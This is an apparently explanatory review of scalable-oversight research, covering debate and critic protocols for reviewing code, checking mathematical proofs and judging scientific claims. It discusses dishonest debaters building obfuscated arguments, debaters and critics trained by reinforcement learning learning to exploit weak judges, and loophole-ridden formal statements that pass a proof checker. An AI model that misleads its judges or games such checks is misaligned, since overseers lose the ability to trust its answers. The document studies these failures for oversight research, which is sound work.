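All these experiments score the judge's choice of answer. A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, and can also be right for a bad reason. For example, it might reject a physics solution because the final number looks too large, when the actual mistake is a missing minus sign in the third line. It would get the same score as a judge who found the mistake, but might accept an equally wrong solution whose final number looked more reasonable.

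*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that can distinguish between these judges. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Experts have checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, marked where the reasoning goes wrong or described the mistake. A model must decide whether each solution is correct and, if it is flawed, name the error. Another model then checks whether that error matches the one the expert found.

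A model that is good at judging whether a solution is correct isn't necessarily good at identifying the error. On GPQA questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but noticeably worse at naming the errors. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed GPQA solutions and the right error in 80% of the medical ones. A single clinician named the right error in 34% of the medical solutions, though Recchia and colleagues note that several clinicians together might have done better.

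The hardest part of the test uses arguments about computer programs. Each argument is right about whether a program works but gives faulty reasons. The best model explained what was wrong in only 40% of them, and a human expert in 26%. Such arguments are a particular problem for debate, because an honest debater can win with a bad argument and the scorer will record a success. The low human score may also mean that experts often disagree about how to describe these faults.

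Recchia and colleagues tested models as critics and didn't compare protocols, so their results can't show whether debate or consultancy would help a judge find errors. Researchers could use the datasets to test this by running a debate about a flawed solution, then checking whether the winning debater had identified the real flaw and whether the judge had noticed. If accuracy fell on harder problems, they could also find out whether judges were failing to understand good criticism or debaters were turning to false criticism. The second would be worse for training, because it would mean debaters were being rewarded for misleading the judge.

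The hidden-story test has no close equivalent to naming an error. Judges usually decide which account of a story fits the quotes better, and they aren't scored on explaining what was wrong with the other account. *FindTheFlaws* is also partly artificial, because experts or models deliberately inserted many of the errors. A model trying to deceive its supervisor might make subtler ones.

### How comparable the tasks and studies are

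Comparisons within Kenton and colleagues' study are the most reliable because the models and most of the instructions stayed the same across tasks, but the tasks still differ in how plausible the wrong answers are. The QuALITY questions came from Khan and colleagues' filtered set, which has tempting wrong answers. For most of the other multiple-choice questions, the team picked a wrong answer at random, and it was sometimes easy to dismiss. The wrong maths programs were real mistakes by a model, and the wrong logic arguments were made by swapping "is" and "is not". A dishonest debater therefore had a much stronger case on some tasks than on others, whether or not there was a hidden text.

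Comparing their results with Khan and colleagues' is harder. They adapted Khan and colleagues' instructions, replacing "quote" with "passage" because models asked for quotes had tended to look only for things that characters said. Their debaters chose among four drafts instead of 16, and the debater model made the choice instead of a separate copy that couldn't see the text. The models also differed, and the Gemini judges seemed to rate GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models favour writing like their own. Any of these differences could partly explain why stronger debaters helped less. The hidden-text tasks included QuALITY itself, so a change of subject can't be the whole explanation.

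The scores from different studies don't measure the same thing either. An accuracy of 50% is chance in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and in Jiang and colleagues' once the experts have offered their two answers, but it is far above chance for Jiang and colleagues' unaided judge. Engels and colleagues report ratings instead of accuracies. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe software they have released for running different protocols and scoring them all with the agent score difference. If more studies used a common measure like this, it would be much easier to see whether a result had carried over.

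All three comparisons of debate used language models as judges, and none trained the experts on the judge's decisions. They therefore can't show whether people would benefit more from debate on science or logic questions than weak models did, or whether training would teach debaters to use their replies better. The models are also old. The best current models would make almost no errors on many of the questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro and its judges found difficult, so there would be little for debate to correct. A new version of the study would need harder questions with trustworthy answers, which are expensive to write.

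## Reviewing code

Hard questions with trustworthy answers are easier to find in programming than in most fields, because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the correct output. Reviewing code is also a form of oversight people already do every day. Coding agents write code faster than anyone can read it, and someone has to decide what to accept.

The task differs from the hidden-story test in what the judge lacks, what anyone can check, what the judge decides, and how the scorer knows the truth.

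| | Hidden story | Contest programming problem | Change to a real project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge lacks | The story | Skill or time to follow the program | Skill, time and often knowledge of the rest of the project |
| What someone can check | Whether a quote is in the story | What the program does with a given input | The same, though the right output may be unclear |
| What the judge decides | Which of two answers is right | Whether one program is correct | Whether to accept the change, reject it or ask for more work |
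| How the scorer knows the truth | The question writer and careful readers | Hidden tests | Tests, experienced maintainers or later failures |

A code reviewer can usually open every file, so an ability gap matters more here than an information gap. The reviewer also can't assume that exactly one of two answers is right. The program may have several flaws or none, and the reviewer isn't given a list of them.

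### An input that breaks the program

Suppose a function should report whether a year is a leap year, but it returns true for every year divisible by four. A critic says that it fails for 1900. The judge runs it on 1900, gets true, and looks up the rule, which is that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Since 1900 is not, the function is wrong regardless of what its author says.

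Running the program shows what it does with 1900, and a reference book gives the correct result. The judge needed to know both, but didn't need to be skilled enough to think of trying 1900. A verified quote from a story is weaker evidence, because the other side can answer with a different quote or reading, and the judge still has to weigh them.

However, no number of successful runs proves that a program is right, even though a single failing input proves that it is wrong. A judge who approves a program is therefore partly trusting that the critic searched hard and reported what it found.

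Some flaws don't show up in any short test. For example, a booking site might check whether a seat is free and then mark it as sold. This works for any single request. But if two customers ask for the same seat at almost the same moment, both checks can succeed before the site records either sale. To see the problem, the judge has to follow an argument about the order of events.

In other cases the test is easy to run, but the judge doesn't know what the output should be. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, using Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, including one in the leap-year rule, on every run. When spotting the bug took specialist knowledge, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In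 all five reviews, Claude criticized something else and called the method correct. The percentages mean little with so few functions, but the failure makes sense because the code alone may not show which method its users need.

### Early critics and debates about code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI moved oversight research from science-fiction stories to code from real assistant tasks. They used RLHF to train a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in model-written code, so that people could rate the code more accurately. On code with bugs that people had inserted, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones. Such critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, so people still had to check the critiques.

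Researchers at New York University tried a more ambitious test, in which people who had never programmed judged arguments about code. Each question asked which of two outputs a function would produce from a given input. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team ran two pilots, then dropped the project, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Khan and colleagues had used hidden stories partly to avoid the same problem.

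### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues avoided it by not assigning anyone a wrong answer. In their May 2026 experiments, a proposer wrote a solution, and a critic, which was a copy of the same model, was free to agree with it. The baseline was open consultancy. The tasks were 976 contest programming problems, scored with hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where every cell of the answer had to be right.

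The measure they used in place of accuracy is called macro-F1. It starts with a separate F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it, and recall is how often the judge gives it in cases that deserve it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Suppose a judge reviews 100 programs, of which 75 work. If the judge approves all 100, accuracy is 75%, but macro-F1 is only 43 out of 100, because the judge never identifies a broken program. A judge who approves 65 of the working programs and rejects 15 of the broken ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 73. A large gain in macro-F1 can therefore come with a much smaller gain in accuracy.

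| Proposer / judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
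| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

The gains came mostly from rejecting more of the wrong programs. With the larger Qwen pair, approvals of wrong programs fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%, while rejections of working programs stayed at about 3.5%. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate on code, because the judge needed someone to look for faults and the second consultant only defended its own solution.

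In the three successful pairs, the critic told right solutions from wrong ones more accurately than the judge did when the judge saw only the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at this, and the critic in the smallest pair was only 0.7 points better. In every pair, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that wasn't enough for a pair to succeed.

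The judge also had to check the criticism. The last column of the table shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right, based on Claude Opus's labels of the transcripts. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking for itself when there was a critic.

This two-part condition is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs. Neither part held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show whether debate would work if only one did. No person verified the labels from Claude Opus. The two null results don't rule out a small benefit, since the experiment could reliably detect only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

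Rebuttals made little difference. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time with or without the speeches after the critic's first statement. Once a critic has named an input that breaks a program, there is probably little left to argue about. For labelling answers, Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter protocol with one solution, one independent critique and a verdict. They leave open whether rebuttals would help in training.

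### Did the judges check the critic or believe it?

One transcript shows the protocol working well. The problem was to build a tree, a branching diagram, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The program used the number of points in the tree as the minimum total, but the critic pointed out that the true minimum was nearly twice that. The judge had approved the program without the critic after rerunning the sample cases by hand. With the critic's help, it tried a total of three for a tree with three points and found that the smallest possible total was five.

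A gpt-oss judge did much worse with an easier check. The critic correctly warned that a short program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence. Running the program would have exposed the mistake, but the judges only read the code and worked through it themselves. Critics also objected to working programs in 3% to 11% of their decisions on the programming problems, and many of these objections were based on a false account of the program's steps.

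So these experiments had no equivalent of the verified quote. Software could have run each input that a critic named and shown the judge the output, much as Khan and colleagues' software confirmed quotations. Debate might then have helped the weaker judges too.

Even the successful judges may have supervised less than the table suggests. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, reports that the recall of the judge in the larger Qwen pair fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of the fall is because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but the researchers think the judge was probably often just accepting the critic's view, which a judge can do even when it writes out a check. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, about what we would expect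 if the judge had simply believed the critic.

That would be dangerous with a critic that wanted to mislead. The critic in these experiments was free to agree and did best by being right, so a commenter on the post said it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research needs adversarial tests. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their protocol wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial protocols under training. In most hidden-story experiments, one debater always had to defend a falsehood. The code results are therefore better evidence about getting an honest second opinion than about catching a deceptive expert.

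The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more often and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when both judges are guessing. The researchers calculated that two judges who guessed, but approved as often as the real ones did for the larger Qwen pair, would differ by only about one point in macro-F1. Debate also raised plain accuracy, by 7.6 points for that pair and by about 11 points for Gemini and Opus. The improvement is real, though smaller than readers may assume from the headline figures.

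The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The main prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic than it had under the main prompt. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate. When they replaced the judge with a model as large as the critic, the gain under the main prompt was only 3.3 points. This fits their explanation, since a judge that can already spot the faults benefits less from a critic.

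### When the tests are wrong

The same group had reported nearly the opposite result a few months earlier. In a February 2026 forum report, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding tasks and puzzles. The worst case was a format in which two GPT-5-mini debaters each wrote a program. The judge, GPT-5-nano, approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate, 39% after consultancy, and 30% when it saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge that sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

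The May paper instead cites faulty tests and unclear problem descriptions as the cause. The coding tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems, and a later review found possible faults in 57% of the original problems. One problem asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but passing its test required one date fewer. Two debaters wrote programs that followed the description, and the judge approved both, but both failed the test.

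Bad labels make such results hard to trust, but they don't fully explain this one. The scorer used the same kind of tests for debate and consultancy, so faulty tests could produce the difference only if debate made the judge more willing to approve valid programs that failed those tests. That is possible, but the credulous judge is still a plausible explanation. The May experiments don't settle which explanation is right, because they used different models, a single proposer and other programming problems.

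Tests of changes to real software have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject good work because they require details that aren't in the instructions. Others check too little and accept incomplete work.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied patches (small changes to existing code) that had passed one set of tests but might fail a stricter one. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites, and could write and run their own tests. The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the 55 patches that counted as wrong, depending on the model and its effort setting.

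Reviewers who can run a program can still miss a bug if they don't think of the right input. But for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the reviewers' mistakes may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that makes a tool for reviewing AI-written code.

### People reviewing AI-written code

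A project may not want a patch even if it does what was asked. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They judged that about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to merge into the project. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

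That estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They would have merged only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, so expert judgment is a noisy gold label too. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and got only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise a patch after feedback. For these reasons, METR does not treat the result as a limit on what such systems can do.

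In ordinary projects, developers propose a change through a "pull request", which others can discuss before merging it. Many pull requests from AI agents get no review at all, according to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Other agents do much of the reviewing, and people often steer the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. When people review AI-written code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that their comments cover documentation, style and security as well as testing. A judge in a contest experiment considers only whether the program works.

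Acceptance rates show how reviewers treat AI-written code, but not whether the reviewers are right. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. Most rejections had to do with the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes meant to make software faster. Someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of human ones, and projects merged almost all of the approved requests in both groups. The lower approval rate for agents could mean that reviewers found more faults in their work, or that reviewers were warier of it. Neither study shows how many harmful changes were accepted.

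Companies now also use AI to help review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI uses on all its own pull requests. They say CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines often misses how they affect the rest of the program, so the new one can search the whole project and run code. With this access, it found more of the serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. The information gap returns in real projects, because the reviewer can see everything but nobody has time to read it all.

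Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but the figure doesn't measure the bugs the reviewer missed. The researchers warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

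Contest problems resemble this work in an important way, because the judge has to follow what a program does and a good critic can make that much easier by naming an input to try. But a contest problem comes with a full description and a self-contained program, and the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments had to decide only whether the program gave the right output. The debaters in the programming experiments had instructions to ignore speed and memory use and to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem. In a real project, choosing the right reading is often part of the review. A closer test would use changes to real projects, run each input the critic names, and have several maintainers mark the judge's verdicts.

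## Checking mathematical proofs

A judge who can't follow a mathematical proof lacks the ability, or the time, since some proofs run to thousands of pages. The judge already has the whole proof, so quoting from it won't help the way quoting from a hidden story does.

The standard for judging a proof is also stricter. In the story experiments, the judge picks whichever of two answers fits the evidence better, and several passages may support the right one. A proof is valid only if every step is valid, so one false step in a thousand can leave the conclusion unsupported, even if it is true.

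Checkable evidence can be as small as a line of arithmetic or as large as a whole proof, if somebody has translated the proof into a language that proof-checking software can read. Gold labels are easier to get in mathematics than in most fields. Problems with numerical answers have an answer key, but scoring proofs requires specialists or software.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose an expert claims that any whole number whose square is divisible by 12 is itself divisible by 12, and offers this proof:

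1. The square is divisible by 12, so it is divisible by 3 and by 4.
2. Since 3 divides the square, 3 divides the number.
3. Since 4 divides the square, 4 divides the number.
4. A number divisible by both 3 and 4 is divisible by 12.

The opponent objects only to step 3 and gives 6 as a counterexample. Its square, 36, is divisible by 4, but 6 is not. The judge can confirm this without knowing why step 2 is valid and the similar-looking step 3 is not. (Step 2 works because 3 is prime.) The expert can't make the proof valid by defending the other steps.

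The same method could work for a much longer proof. The opponent says whether the error is in the first or the second half, then does the same for that half, and so on. Ten choices reduce a proof of 1,024 steps to a single step, which is all the judge has to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that a judge with little computing power could settle far harder problems this way if the debaters played perfectly.

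Judges may still get the last step wrong, as the model judging logic puzzles in the 2024 nine-task comparison often did. A step can also be harder to assess on its own. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which each person saw one step of an argument. Their judgments varied widely, and combining them gave an unreliable verdict.

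### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Narrowing works only if the opponent knows where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that the opponent often didn't. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and revised the rules whenever they found a problem. Even after these revisions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments".

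Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had found. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is, by arguing that it has no factor between 1 and some number X, and none between X and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the debate moves to one of the two ranges, the dishonest debater splits that range again.

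Suppose a debater splits a claim into ten parts, splits each part into ten, and then does so once more. That makes 1,000 small claims, and only one of them is false. An opponent who has to guess will find it in one debate out of 1,000. In the others, the judge checks a small claim that turns out to be true. The judge would see nearly the same thing if the argument were sound and a dishonest opponent insisted it had a mistake. Random checks don't solve this, because the judge would have to check 950 of the 1,000 claims to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. By then, as Barnes and Christiano point out, the debaters may as well write out the whole argument and have someone or something check all of it.

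They doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, while errors in the proof of the primality test should be fairly easy to find, so failing to find one in that proof is some evidence that it is correct. The physics arguments worried them more. They thought it was possible to build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about one small claim.

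### Betting on where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge.

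The prover gains points if it bets in the right direction and loses points if it doesn't. The number of points depends on how far off the probability was. The estimator's score is the reverse. Before the last round, the rules compare the estimator's earlier probability with the one its new estimates imply, so the estimator can also lose points for being inconsistent.

Suppose an argument depends on ten subclaims all being true, but one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can express this by giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the argument as a whole no chance. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time, and wrong once in ten and lose 0.9. On average, the prover therefore gains nothing from the false argument (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0).

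The problem is that a dishonest estimator can give the same answer when all ten subclaims are true. Its probability for each subclaim is then off by only 10 percentage points, but its estimate for the whole argument is off by 100. The prover can gain only 0.1 by exposing the error in any one subclaim's probability, which is a poor reward for a correct proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover will do well therefore holds only if the argument is "stable". An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of error of at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a reasonably small number. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable example, the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is only 4, however many studies there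 are.

This number largely determines whether training is practical. With *d* levels of subclaims, getting a useful signal takes roughly ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates. For three levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 10, which is no better than guessing where the flaw is, and 64 when ρ is 4.

Proofs are therefore close to the worst case for this protocol. If an argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still defeat it when it is false, but the protocol will also reject it when it is true. The guarantee also assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument, that the person's final judgment is right, and that training finds the strategies the theory predicts. It covers average results over many questions, so some individual debates may reward the wrong side.

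The paper also shows how easily a proof can go wrong. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the error.

### Could this happen with a story?

An obfuscated argument about a QuALITY story is hard to imagine. Both debaters can read all 5,000 or so tokens, so they can easily search the whole text for a flaw. The argument is short, and each part usually supports the answer independently. If a debater misreads one clue about a spy's motive, the other clues may still support the answer, and the opponent can quote a passage that supports the other motive.

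In a story, the closest thing to an obfuscated argument might be an argument about mood or character. A debater could offer twenty small, plausible readings of a captain's behaviour and conclude that he is a coward. The opponent might be sure that this is wrong without being able to say which reading is mistaken. But the experimenters tried to filter out questions that careful readers disputed, and a debater with a few hundred words has little room for twenty readings. Good results on stories are therefore almost no evidence of how well debate copes with obfuscated arguments.

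Even so, the first attempt to train language models under the prover-estimator rules used QuALITY. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) in both roles. Neither role clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training teaches, and say model size isn't the only problem. They may be right, but models that can't break a claim into relevant parts are a poor test of the theory. Guan and Hou also kept the debates too shallow for obfuscation to arise, and didn't measure it.

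### Training debaters on mathematics problems

Mathematics is more useful for studying what happens when debaters train against a judge who struggles to follow them. Wells and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematical reasoning, with a weaker language model as the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Developers want more accurate solutions, but on a task without gold labels they would have only the judge's verdicts to go by, and training would have made those less trustworthy.

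*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues argue that the problems Wells and colleagues used were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them before training and judge most solutions correctly. Their own problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions and also played a critic arguing that the solutions were wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

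| Source of the training reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. That improvement was only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened later in training. Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy fell after its peak. With a critic, both held up for much longer. This matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

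The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words to get this result. In early trials without a limit, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time. The researchers think that training on debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. A drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Replies seem to have mattered more here than in most of the story experiments. When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. It makes sense that a reply would help when a critic has learned to object to everything.

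However, the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution that reached the right answer through a bad argument counted as correct, so the experiment doesn't show that debate can teach a model to write valid proofs.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Some results are hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture was about maps defined by polynomials, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It held that if such a map's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, then other polynomials can reverse the map. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. A checker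 only has to confirm that the determinant is a constant other than zero and that the map sends two different points to the same place. The checker doesn't need to trust the system that found the counterexample or know how it did so.

A proof that something is always true rarely has such a short check. One way to rule out obfuscated arguments is to make the debaters write out every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol of this kind. The protocol still needs only a few human judgments, and an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But the debaters must write out the whole argument, however long it is, instead of expanding only the part in dispute.

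A proof assistant such as Lean requires even more detail, but nobody has to read it all. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs, and a component called the kernel checks every logical step. Proofs written for people skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier work. Somebody has to fill all of this in before the proof will pass Lean's check, which until recently took people years.

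AI agents have made it much faster to write proofs that a computer can check. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The team's paper *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) also reports a problem in the published argument for one important part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The new proof avoids the problem by using a different argument.

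Software like Lean removes the need for an opponent who can find the error. A false argument may go unrefuted in a debate because nobody can say which step is wrong, but Lean requires the author to prove every step. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it would have to prove both claims, and at least one proof would fail.

### What the formal statement means

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Zhang and colleagues mention the same limitation in a method that translates informal proofs into formal ones, where the formal theorem may not match the original claim.

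Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as "for every even number *n* greater than 2, there are primes *p* and *q* such that *n* − *p* − *q* = 0", using natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. With *n* = 10, the primes 7 and 5 satisfy the formula, even though they add up to 12. Any large enough primes would work, so the statement is trivial to prove. Lean would accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

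Checking a theorem's statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. When a team at Anthropic had Claude agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote everything else, about 13 million lines, in 11 days. To check that they proved the right theorem, a person has to read that line, the definitions it depends on, and any assumptions the proof makes. A misleading name on one of the 30,000 or so intermediate theorems doesn't matter, because the final theorem still follows from what Lean checked.

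Fermat's theorem is about whole numbers and powers, which have standard definitions. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states it briefly, but the statement depends on definitions of 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families. It defines most of the exceptional groups by listing generators and the equations they obey, and a slip in such a list could easily go unnoticed. The file also contains an axiom that makes Lean accept any statement without proof. That is reasonable in a file meant only to state theorems, but in a supposed proof it would make the check worthless. Fortunately, Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

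The people who run such projects divide the work accordingly. The Lean website has a leaderboard for AI systems that formalise mathematics. Solutions are checked automatically, but new problems need a careful review before they join the benchmark. A team from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick has formalised four theorems that form part of the classification. One of the team's main difficulties was telling whether a formal version was faithful to the original text, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). Its system stops and refers uncertain cases to a person.

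Debate might work well for some of these questions. In the Goldbach example, a critic could point to 10, 7 and 5. The judge would only need to know what the conjecture means to see that those numbers satisfy the formula but shouldn't. A mistake in the definition of an exceptional group would be much harder to expose, because the judge would first have to know which group the author meant.

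## Judging scientific claims

No software can check a claim about the world the way Lean checks a proof. Whether a drug shortens an illness depends on what happens to the people who take it, and a judge has to rely on other people's reports of that.

The judge usually lacks both information and ability. Nobody has read every relevant study, and a layperson who had them all wouldn't know how to tell careful work from careless work. The checkable evidence includes quotations, data and calculations, but its many sources vary widely in quality. The judge may also have to decide how likely a claim is to be true or, for a medical claim, which patients it holds for, instead of simply whether it is true. The gold label is usually what specialists accepted when the answer key was written, and they are sometimes wrong.

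A hidden story avoids most of these problems. The text is complete, both debaters can search all of it, and almost nothing outside it is relevant to the answer. The judge also almost never starts with an opinion.

### A genuine quotation from a bad study

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a herbal extract shortens colds. One quotes a trial report: "Patients who took the extract recovered two days sooner." Software confirms that the report contains these words. But the trial had only 24 patients, and all of them knew what they were taking. The opponent quotes a trial that gave half of its 3,000 patients a dummy pill and found no difference in recovery time.

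Both quotes are genuine, so an exact-match check gives them the same mark. To choose between them, the judge has to understand why the dummy pill and the number of patients matter. The software would probably help more if it also showed each study's size and design, and whether the journal had retracted it.

A quote from a story can mislead by leaving out context, but the missing context is in the same text, where an opponent can find it. In science, the missing context may be in a different paper or an unpublished trial, so an honest opponent who finds no evidence against a quote from a paper can't be sure that none exists.

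### Judges who start with an opinion

A judge's starting opinion can decide the verdict even if the judge weighs the evidence perfectly. Suppose a debate produces evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply the starting odds by four. A judge who began at 50% should end at 80%, but one who began at 10% should end at 31%. If the claim is true, the scorer will mark the sceptical judge wrong, although that judge responded to the evidence correctly. Story experiments can't show this effect, because nearly every judge starts at about 50%.

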